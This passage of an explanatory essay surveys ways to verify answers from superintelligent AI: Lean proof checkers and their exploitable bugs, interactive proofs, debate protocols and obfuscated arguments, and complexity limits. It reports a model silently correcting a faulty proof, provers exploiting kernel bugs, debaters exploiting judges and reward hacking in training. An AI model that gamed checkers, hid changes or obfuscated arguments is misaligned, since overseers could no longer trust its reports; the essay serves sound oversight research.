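They also point out that a formal proof may differ from the written proof it accompanies. When a user asked ChatGPT to put a faulty proof about a polynomial into Lean, it fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof. In OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in Lean. Such differences matter to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it, though not to a verifier who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

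### A prover that attacks the checker

A superintelligent system might look for a flaw in the checker instead of looking for a proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes a tool for judging proofs from people or systems that might cheat. The verifier writes the theorem in one file, and the prover supplies another file with the same theorem and a proof. The tool checks that the two statements match, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

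A proof's list of axioms can reveal a trick. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof a few lines long. The proof exploits a Lean function that gave one result by definition and another when compiled. That mismatch was enough to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The trick was detectable because the proof needed an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler.

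A bug in the kernel itself is worse. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture is that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 always leads to 1. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, by exploiting a different bug in each. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report. Lean (2026) warned that the kernel bug could defeat the comparison tool too.

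Paulson (2026) knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed (*Why is it all in the kernel?*). De Moura replies that the second checker still helped, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. Requiring two bugs is a reasonable defence against accidents, but a capable prover could search for both. Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked (*Riemann con leche*).

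Breitner's remedy is a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. He supervised Claude in writing one, called con-leche. In November 2026, mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the reliability proof assumes set theory is consistent. The second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The compiler and the hardware could still have faults, so there is a second version in another programming language.

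Proofs can also be too large to check easily. Compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, according to the Xena post. Another project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method of running independent checkers does not scale that far.

### Proof by questioning

A verifier can learn more by questioning a prover than by reading a written proof. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. With high probability, the verifier must accept a true claim from an honest prover and reject a false claim whatever the prover does. The challenges must be random because a prover that could foresee them could write out the whole conversation in advance, and that text would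 be an ordinary certificate.

The most important example is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. Suppose the prover claims that exactly three of the four combinations of true and false values for *x* and *y* make the formula "*x* or *y*" true. All arithmetic is modulo 13, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 13.

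1. The formula becomes the polynomial g(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The claim is that g(0, 0) + g(0, 1) + g(1, 0) + g(1, 1) = 3.
2. The prover adds up the two values of *y* but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, s(*x*) = *x* + 1. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 5. Since s(5) = 6, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6.
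4. The prover sends t(*y*) = g(5, *y*) = 5 − 4*y*. The verifier checks that t(0) + t(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
5. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 7. Then t(7) = −23, which is 3 modulo 13. The verifier works out g(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 directly, gets the same value, and accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 4. In step 2 it must send a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2*x* + 1. The true line is *x* + 1, and two different lines agree in at most one point, here *x* = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the false claim is accepted. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend the value 11 when the true value is 6. It must then send another false line, which again agrees with the true one in at most one point. The prover's best chance of success is 1/13 + (12/13 × 1/13) = 25/169, or about 15%. Ten independent runs reduce it to about one in 200 million.

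The method is useful because each extra variable doubles the number of combinations but adds only one round. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,000 brackets of three parts each, the verifier can calculate modulo a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, so that a nonzero count cannot wrap round to zero. The chance that the verifier accepts a false count is then at most 3,000 in 2³⁰⁰. The prover can use this method to show that no combination makes the formula true, which is a coNP claim of the kind that probably has no short certificate.

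Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. Conversely, a program with polynomial memory can work through all possible conversations and find the prover's best strategy. Interactive proofs therefore cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. One of these problems is deciding which player can force a win from a given Hex position. Beating everyone at Hex would show only that a superintelligent system plays better than they do, but with an interactive proof it could convince them that it can win from its position however its opponent plays.

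If the verifier's choices are really random and the prover can't see them early, the guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, so no amount of intelligence gets around it. But in the example with 300 variables, the known methods may require an honest prover to add up about 2³⁰⁰ terms. A system that found the answer by insight would still have to do that work, or find a shortcut, to prove the answer.

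### Proofs that a computation was done correctly

For many practical computations, the prover's work is feasible. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 how to prove the results of highly parallel computations interactively, with a prover that needs only polynomial time.

Cryptography can compress such a proof into a single short message. The prover records every step of the computation and encodes the record so that one wrong step changes most of the encoded version. It then publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that fixes the encoded record without revealing it all, and reveals the record at a few random places. The prover calculates those places from the hash, so it doesn't need to exchange messages with the verifier. The proof may take up less than a kilobyte, and checking it can take milliseconds even if the computation took hours. Producing the proof usually takes far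 more computing than the original computation did.

Unlike the sum-check protocol, these proofs are secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Proofs of false results exist, and the verifier relies on nobody being able to find them, so the guarantee is weaker against a superintelligent system. The design can also be flawed. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false results in one such system, whichever hash function it used. They wrote a program that calculates the hash itself and so obtains in advance the questions used to check it.

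A proof of this kind also establishes only that a certain program gave a certain output. It can show that a company ran the model its customer paid for, but not that the model's answer was right.

### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024, Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training models to prove each answer to a fixed verifier. Their test case was the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 212 and 159, the model should answer 53 and give the multipliers 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none can be larger.

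The verifier rejects every wrong answer from any model, however it was trained. This is a better guarantee than a high test score, which doesn't show whether any particular answer is right. Training affects only how often a model proves a right answer. A small transformer trained on examples of accepted proofs gave the right divisor about 99% of the time but proved it only about 60% of the time. When the examples also included the intermediate steps of the calculation, it proved about 96% of its answers.

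The same idea works with Lean as the verifier. AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned by attempting millions of formal statements and being rewarded for proofs that Lean accepted. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day have studied the case where the verifier is also a trained model. A trained verifier extends the method to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, such as judging whether a piece of code is correct, but no theorem guarantees soundness, so it has to be measured in experiments.

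### Two entangled provers

A verifier can question two provers separately and compare their answers, as police do with suspects. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in 1990 that adding the second prover extends interactive proofs from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes deciding who wins with perfect play from a given chess position on a board of any size.

If the provers share entangled quantum particles, they can convince the verifier of far more. Measurements on such particles give results correlated in ways that no plan agreed in advance could reproduce. Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved in 2020 that two such provers, unable to communicate, can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a given program halts. If the program never halts, no strategy convinces the verifier more than half the time, and repeating the test makes that chance arbitrarily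 small. The theorem is known as MIP* = RE, where RE is the class of problems for which some program eventually confirms every "yes" answer.

The correlations let the verifier test which quantum state the provers hold. It can then have them generate long random questions for themselves by measuring that state, so its messages can be much shorter. Repeating this compression lets the verifier check a computation of any length with a short exchange.

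This does not solve the halting problem, because the provers have to know that the program halts and the verifier only checks their claim. No computable function of the program's length limits how much entanglement they need. Provers who followed the protocol for the longest-running six-state machine in the busy beaver game would need more particles than the universe contains. The provers also cannot show that a program runs forever, so if the six-state machine Antihydra never halts, the method cannot help prove it.

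### Where proof gives out

Some true statements can be proved in a given theory only by proofs too long to write down. Let T be a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, and let P be the sentence "P has no proof in T of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If P had such a proof, T could also prove that the proof exists, and so would prove both P and its negation. Since T is consistent, there is no such proof, and P is true. P does have a longer proof in T, which goes through every text of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and shows that none of them is a proof of P. But any proof of P in T has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

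The argument just given proves P in a few lines because it assumes that T is consistent. A stronger theory can shorten some proofs enormously. A superintelligent system might therefore ask people to accept a new axiom so that it could give a short proof of its answer. The checker would confirm that the answer follows from the axiom, but people would need some other reason to believe the axiom.

Other questions have no formal statement to prove. This can happen even in mathematics, when a question asks for an answer instead of a proof. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, written as a request for a statement equivalent to the hypothesis. A prover can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, and the checker will accept it because any statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires every answer to this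 type of challenge to be checked again, possibly by a person.

A mathematician can fix that challenge by allowing only the answers "true" and "false". Most questions people would want to ask a superintelligent system are harder to fix. For example, whether a patient should have an operation depends on pain, risk and what the patient would choose, and nobody knows how to write a theorem whose proof would answer that question.

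## Checking an answer that rests on human judgement

An AI system that recommends surgery may have read hundreds of studies, calculated the risks and weighed what the patient wants. A computer can check the calculations, but only a person can settle some of the other steps, such as whether a study's method is sound or a risk is worth taking. There may be far too many of these steps to ask a person about each one.

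### A person as an oracle

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher tells an AI system to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. These instructions are a program written in plain language, but deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgement.

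Theorists therefore represent the person as an oracle that answers yes or no. The AI system runs the program by predicting the person's answer to each question. The verifier must check whether the person's real answers would have led to the same result, but can ask the person only a few of the questions.

The interactive proofs that work for mathematical questions do not carry over to questions of human judgement. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier must know the formula to turn it into a polynomial, but nobody has a formula for a person's judgement. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that one would have to "read the code" that implements it. The proof that IP = PSPACE therefore fails when the computation consults an oracle.

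Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no other interactive proof works for every computation with an oracle either. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain why in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a person would accept every one. If the prover hides one bad clause, a verifier who has the person check 100 random clauses has a 1% chance of finding it. When the answer about one clause reveals nothing about the others, the person must check nearly all of them for the verifier to be confident that the contract is acceptable.

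### Two systems that disagree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system that attacks the first one's answer. The two systems take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

For example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second system replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather, because a debate follows only the line of argument that both sides expect to be decisive.

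A single line of argument can settle a question about an enormous number of facts. Suppose a system, the defender, claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25.

1. The defender must say how many of the primes are in each half of the range. It claims 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The two numbers have to add up to 26, so at least one of them is false.
2. The other system, the critic, points to a half with a false count, here the second.
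3. The defender must split that half in the same way, and the critic again points to a false count.
4. After a few more splits only one number is left, say 91, and the defender has to maintain that it is prime. The judge works out that 91 = 7 × 13, and the critic wins.

Counting the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ this way takes 300 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number. A person could also do the final check, such as deciding whether one study is flawed, so the same method could count the flawed studies in a huge literature.

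Irving and colleagues prove that debates with a polynomial number of statements can settle every problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations. Each problem translates into the question of which player can force a win in a game with a polynomial number of moves, like Hex. Two perfect players can answer that question by playing once, because whoever can force a win will do so. The judge only has to know the rules and recognise the winner. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when everyone can consult an oracle.

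But the theorem assumes that both systems always find the best move, however much computing it takes. In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to know which half has the false count. For the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs about 2¹⁵⁰ steps. They describe the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

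"AI Safety via Debate" bases its case for using debate in practice on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which it says has to be tested for each kind of question. The two debating systems must also be about equally able and must really compete. The judge also needs some facts that neither system can fake. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

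### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by counting the bits the judge reads from the debate and the original input. It considers a computation carried out by a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Suppose the circuit has 2³⁰ gates, about a billion, and the defender claims that its output is 0.

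1. The defender writes down the output of every gate.
2. The critic either accepts this record or gives the number of one gate whose recorded output does not follow from its two inputs. If the record itself shows a final output of 1, the critic points to the last gate.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 30 bits, and then the recorded values of the gate's output and two inputs, which take 3 more.
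4. The judge checks that one gate. If it is wrong, or if it is the last gate and its output is 1, the critic wins. Otherwise the defender wins.

If the defender's claim is false, the record must contain a mistake or end in 1, because a record with every gate correct ends in the true output. If the claim is true and the record is honest, the critic has nothing to point to. The judge therefore reads at most 33 bits here, and at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit with *s* gates.

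The same method reduces the judge's work in longer debates. Deciding who won is a computation, so the defender can write out every step of it and the critic can point to an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits, because a verdict based on fewer can depend on only about half a million positions. Letting the judge make random choices saves at most 3 bits.

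The paper's theorems do not support its conclusion that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. If deciding the winner took a circuit with *n*³ gates for an input of *n* bits, the bound for the same input would be about 63 bits. That is still very little to read, but the number of bits is not a good measure of human effort, since a lawyer may need an hour to check one bit that records whether a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number changes when the judge has to consult human values.

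### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a more serious problem, which they found by having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They had already changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For instance, some debaters made an ambiguous statement and decided later what it had meant. Under the new rules, an opponent could question a copy of the debater that did not know which part of the argument was in dispute. But no rule they tried could stop obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the false step.

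Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A dishonest defender claims that it has no factors, and supports this with the sub-claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so the critic knows that at least one sub-claim is false. The defender can keep dividing the range with almost no effort, but to find a false sub-claim at every stage, the critic would have to find a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

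Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the critic could explain to the judge why factoring is hard. The physics debates worried them more. There, a debater defending a false answer chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise, then argued that it supported the answer. After many such steps, some sub-claims were almost certainly false, but nobody could easily tell which.

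Honest arguments looked much like obfuscated ones to the judge. Two partly written honest arguments already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to decide correctly. A step the judge picks at random is always right in an honest argument and almost always right in an obfuscated one.

This weakens the hope that the PSPACE theorem raised. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest system has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions whose full argument is small enough for that system to verify. They suspect that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check one by one.

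### Writing out every step

Obfuscation depends on the defender leaving most of its argument unwritten. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore requires the defender to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Where the argument needs the person's answer to a question, the defender writes down its prediction of that answer. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks it by asking the person at most one question.

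This works for the contract with 10,000 clauses. The critic reads all the clauses, predicts the person's opinion of each, and points to the bad one. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest system does little more work than solving the problem requires, and that the person answers the same number of questions however long the contract is.

Another version allows for people who don't always give the same answer to the same question. The defender predicts the probability that the person will say yes, and the two systems jointly generate a random answer that is yes with that probability. If the critic disputes the probability, the judge estimates it by asking the person repeatedly.

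The drawback is that the full argument may be far too long to write. Suppose a system solves a problem in a million steps using concepts it learned in training, and explaining each step to a person would take another million. The full argument then has 10¹² steps. Letting the defender write its own million steps first and then explain only the one the critic disputes would reduce the total to two million, but it would also allow obfuscated arguments again. The critic would have to know which of the first million steps is false, and the defender could choose steps that neither system can judge.

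### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first appeared June 2025) describes a debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw. The defender, or prover, divides its claim into sub-claims, and the critic, or estimator, gives a probability for each. The defender then chooses one sub-claim to continue with and states whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low. If the defender is right, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the critic's error.

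Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither system knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one the defender chooses is probably true, in which case the critic's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the defender hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to about one point. The defender gains little by exposing such small errors, so obfuscation no longer helps it.

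The critic could try to cheat by giving low probabilities to true claims. To prevent this, each round compares the critic's earlier estimate for a claim with the estimate implied by its new probabilities for the sub-claims, and the last round compares its estimate with a person's judgement. If the critic lies early, it must eventually contradict itself or the person. The possible reward grows every round, so an honest defender who exposes the lie late still ends with a net gain.

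This protection works only if the honest defender's argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the sub-claims have a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each sub-claim at most an ε chance of being wrong leaves the conclusion with at most a ρε chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong.

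The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, and argue that people should be suspicious of arguments that combine many uncertain judgements and depend on every one. Mathematical proofs also depend on every step, and the researchers suggest requiring these to be written in Lean.

The protocol has other limits. The computation the critic needs includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. For ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so it does not cover any particular one. It also means only that the critic has a good strategy against each defender strategy, and the critic's strategy may depend on the defender's. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in the definition of stability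 in the first version of the main theorem.

### Checking one sub-claim at random

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The defender divides its claim into sub-claims and answers each. The critic can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the answers, in which case the defender loses, or choose a sub-claim at random for the next round. A person judges the sub-claim left at the end.

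Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The defender claims that 66 of them, or two thirds, do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, the critic can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, just over one quarter, of picking a paper the defender is wrong about.

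If the defender instead claims that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one error among the 50 is enough to change the conclusion. A random check might have only one chance in 50 of finding it, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets the critic reject such an argument as too sensitive.

To measure sensitivity, the critic gives each sub-claim a weight. The weights in any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is called the fractional block sensitivity, which is ρ in prover-estimator debate. For the claim about 66 papers, each of the 66 sub-claims gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is a little under 4. The critic then picks sub-claims with probability proportional to their weights. If errors have changed the conclusion, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false sub-claim.

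Whether a paper is correct may itself depend on many sub-claims, so the debate continues for several rounds. With *d* rounds, the chance of following a false claim to the end is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. The table compares three kinds of argument with 99 sub-claims at each step and a depth of five.

| The defender's claim at each step | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of the 99 sub-claims are true, and a majority is needed | about 4 | 1,024 |
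| 50 of the 99 are true, and a majority is needed | 50 | 312,500,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

In all three cases, checking every sub-claim would mean checking 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, of them. For the first kind of argument, a single debate has at least a one in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 4,700 debates raise that to 99%.

The guarantee is stronger than prover-estimator debate's because it holds for every individual question and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. The honest defender must still be able to answer every sub-claim it raises.

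Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If the best available argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each step, a checker needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ answers from human judgement to be right 99% of the time, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is about 1,000 answers. If the checker asks for fewer, it will probably miss some set of answers that would change the conclusion.

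The lower bound is consistent with the earlier protocols in which the judge asks only one question, because it counts every time the critic or the judge consults human judgement. In doubly-efficient debate, the critic has to go through every step. The bound assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgement is a black box, which people and systems can question but not analyse. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Li and colleagues doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE can be adapted for this, but they think another way of relaxing the black-box assumption might help.

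### A single prover

Every form of debate needs two systems that really oppose each other. That may be hard to ensure, since programs that can read each other's code may find ways to cooperate. Chen and colleagues therefore returned to a single prover in July 2026. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that no single-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle, so Chen and colleagues added the condition that the computation be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

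Their most efficient protocol for robust computations combines random checks with cryptography:

1. The prover runs the computation, records every question for the person with its predicted answer, and publishes a hash that fixes the record.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the program, using the recorded answers, produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks about 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the person.
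4. The verifier accepts if the person's answers match the record.

If ε is 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the record contains a hundred thousand answers or a hundred million. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 match is at most 13%, and with 600 questions it falls to about 0.2%. If at most 1% are wrong, the result is still correct because the computation is robust. This protocol is secure only against provers that cannot break the cryptography. Another version, by Chen and colleagues, is secure against provers with unlimited computing power but requires more questions when later ones depend on earlier answers.

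The paper also considers oracles that are low-degree polynomials, for which a single question is enough. This could help verify a computation that uses a large database, because any database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement into one.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it does not help with their leading example, a contract in which every passage must be right. If three people check each of 10,000 clauses, the prover can still hide a bad clause by misreporting two of the 30,000 answers. Doubly-efficient debate handles this contract better, provided the critic can read all of it.

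The single prover also needs a fixed program to follow, whereas the defender in Li and colleagues' debate can choose how to divide up the problem as it goes along. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task for which the verifier has no program. People face this problem when they ask a superintelligent system to do something they do not know how to do.

### Experiments with debaters and judges

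The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge, a simple classifier that saw only those pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Experiments with text have produced mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a story when they had little time to read it. Julian Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023, using human debaters who could quote from a story the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

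Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar experiment in 2024. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. The debaters' advantage in these experiments was access to a text, and the judge could rely on genuine quotations from it. If the debater's advantage is better reasoning, the judge cannot use quotations to check that the reasoning is sound. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested tasks without a hidden text in 2024, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

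Recent experiments use debate to train models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a strong model on rewards from a weaker one whose weights stay fixed. In the usual form of this training, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the weaker model scores answers directly, and the strong model may learn to get high scores with wrong answers. In the experiment, this happened less when the weaker model judged debates instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit from debate.

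Debate training by Wells and colleagues in 2026 made a model more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

That October 2026 paper tested whether a panel of judges is harder to mislead than a single judge, varying the number of judges, how different they were, and how their votes were combined. Theoretical work had suggested that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse panel might reduce the risk. The paper reported that people corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models did not. Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every debate in training, so developers use models in their place. If those models do not correct their mistakes as people do, good results with human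 judges may not carry over to training.

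## Estimating what a superintelligent system could not compute

Some of these checks work only if the system being checked cannot solve certain problems. A cryptographic proof, for example, gives no assurance against a system that can break the cryptography. To rely on such a check, people have to estimate which problems would be too hard for a system far more capable than they are, and how sure they can be of that estimate.

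### Three grades of difficulty

The first grade contains problems that no computer can solve, such as the halting problem. The proofs don't rely on any unproved conjecture. A system could solve these problems only with a physical device that computes what Turing machines cannot, and nobody knows how to build one.

Problems in the second grade are solvable, but mathematicians have proved that the computation required grows too fast as the problems get larger. One example is working out which player can force a win at chess on a board of any size. Such a theorem usually describes only the rate of growth, so it doesn't rule out a fast program for the ordinary board of 64 squares. A few theorems give a definite figure for problems of a particular size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that a circuit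 that correctly decides whether each statement of up to 610 symbols is true needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligent system might decide many of these statements one at a time, but it could not build a circuit that decides all of them correctly.

The third grade contains problems that people believe take too much computation to solve. Nobody has found a fast method for them, but nobody has proved that none exists. These problems include NP-complete problems, factoring large numbers and breaking nearly all the cryptography in daily use. Most of the hard problems that matter in practice are in this grade, so most of the uncertainty is here too.

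### How much faster hardware helps

If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to *n* doubles the number of steps. A computer that is a thousand times faster can therefore handle an *n* only about 10 larger in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The table shows the largest *n* that a computer could handle in a year, starting with a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

| Steps needed | 10¹⁸ steps a second | A thousand times faster | A million times faster |
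|---|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 5.6 trillion | 178 trillion | 5,600 trillion |
| *n*³ | 316 million | 3.2 billion | 32 billion |
| 1.307ⁿ | 219 | 245 | 270 |
| 2ⁿ | 84 | 94 | 104 |

Physics also limits computation. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began. A method that takes 2ⁿ operations could finish within that limit only up to *n* = 398. A quantum computer can search 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, which doubles the *n* it can reach. Theorists have proved that no quantum method for blind search does much better.

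A better algorithm can help far more than faster hardware. Trying every possibility for 3-SAT with *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The third row of the table shows roughly the best guarantee known before 2026, which raises the limit from 84 variables to 219. Trying every possibility would require a computer about 2¹³⁵ times as fast to achieve the same gain. The main question about a superintelligent system is therefore which algorithms it might find, and no theorem answers that for problems in the third grade.

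### Hard problems that people solve anyway

People can solve very large instances of some hard problems even without an algorithm that is fast in every case. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, but their program didn't check them one by one. It first solved an easier problem, in which a tour may use fractions of a link between points, to get a lower limit on the length of any real tour. It then added constraints until that limit equalled the length of the best known tour, which proved that tour was the shortest. The work took about 136 years of processor time, shared among many machines.

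The complexity class of a problem is a poor guide to what a capable system could do with the instances it meets. Factoring can be harder in practice than planning tours, even though it is probably not NP-complete. In 2020 researchers needed about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a single 250-digit product of two primes. A program planning a tour through the points on a chip can exploit the patterns they form, whereas the people who chose the primes wanted the number to be hard to factor. A tour planner can also settle for a route that is slightly too long, but an approximate factor is of no use.

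### Does complexity keep AI weak?

Some writers have nevertheless argued from complexity theory that AI cannot become dangerously powerful very quickly. The technologist Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The successor would have about 70% of its designer's intelligence, so there would be no runaway growth.

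In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen disputes the general argument that computational complexity limits the advantage of greater intelligence. According to this argument, most tasks that require intelligence are in difficult complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It would therefore gain only slightly greater rewards, with small long-term consequences. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he thinks nearly all of them are doubtful or false.

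His first objection is that the hardness proofs concern exact answers in the worst case, while an agent can often settle for an approximate answer. Besides the chip, he cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that steers badly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor.

Branwen also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. Two agents can face the same growth in required computation and still differ enormously in what they achieve. Naam's calculation holds computing resources fixed, but a capable system could acquire more. Finally, a small advantage can have large effects. A trader who predicts prices slightly better than others may take most of the profit, reinvest it, and run many copies of the same program.

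These objections defeat the argument that complexity theory guarantees weak AI, but they do not show that AI will be powerful or that it will improve quickly. Naam could be right that each gain in intelligence takes more effort than the last, but we can't settle that question with complexity classes because it is about how AI research goes.

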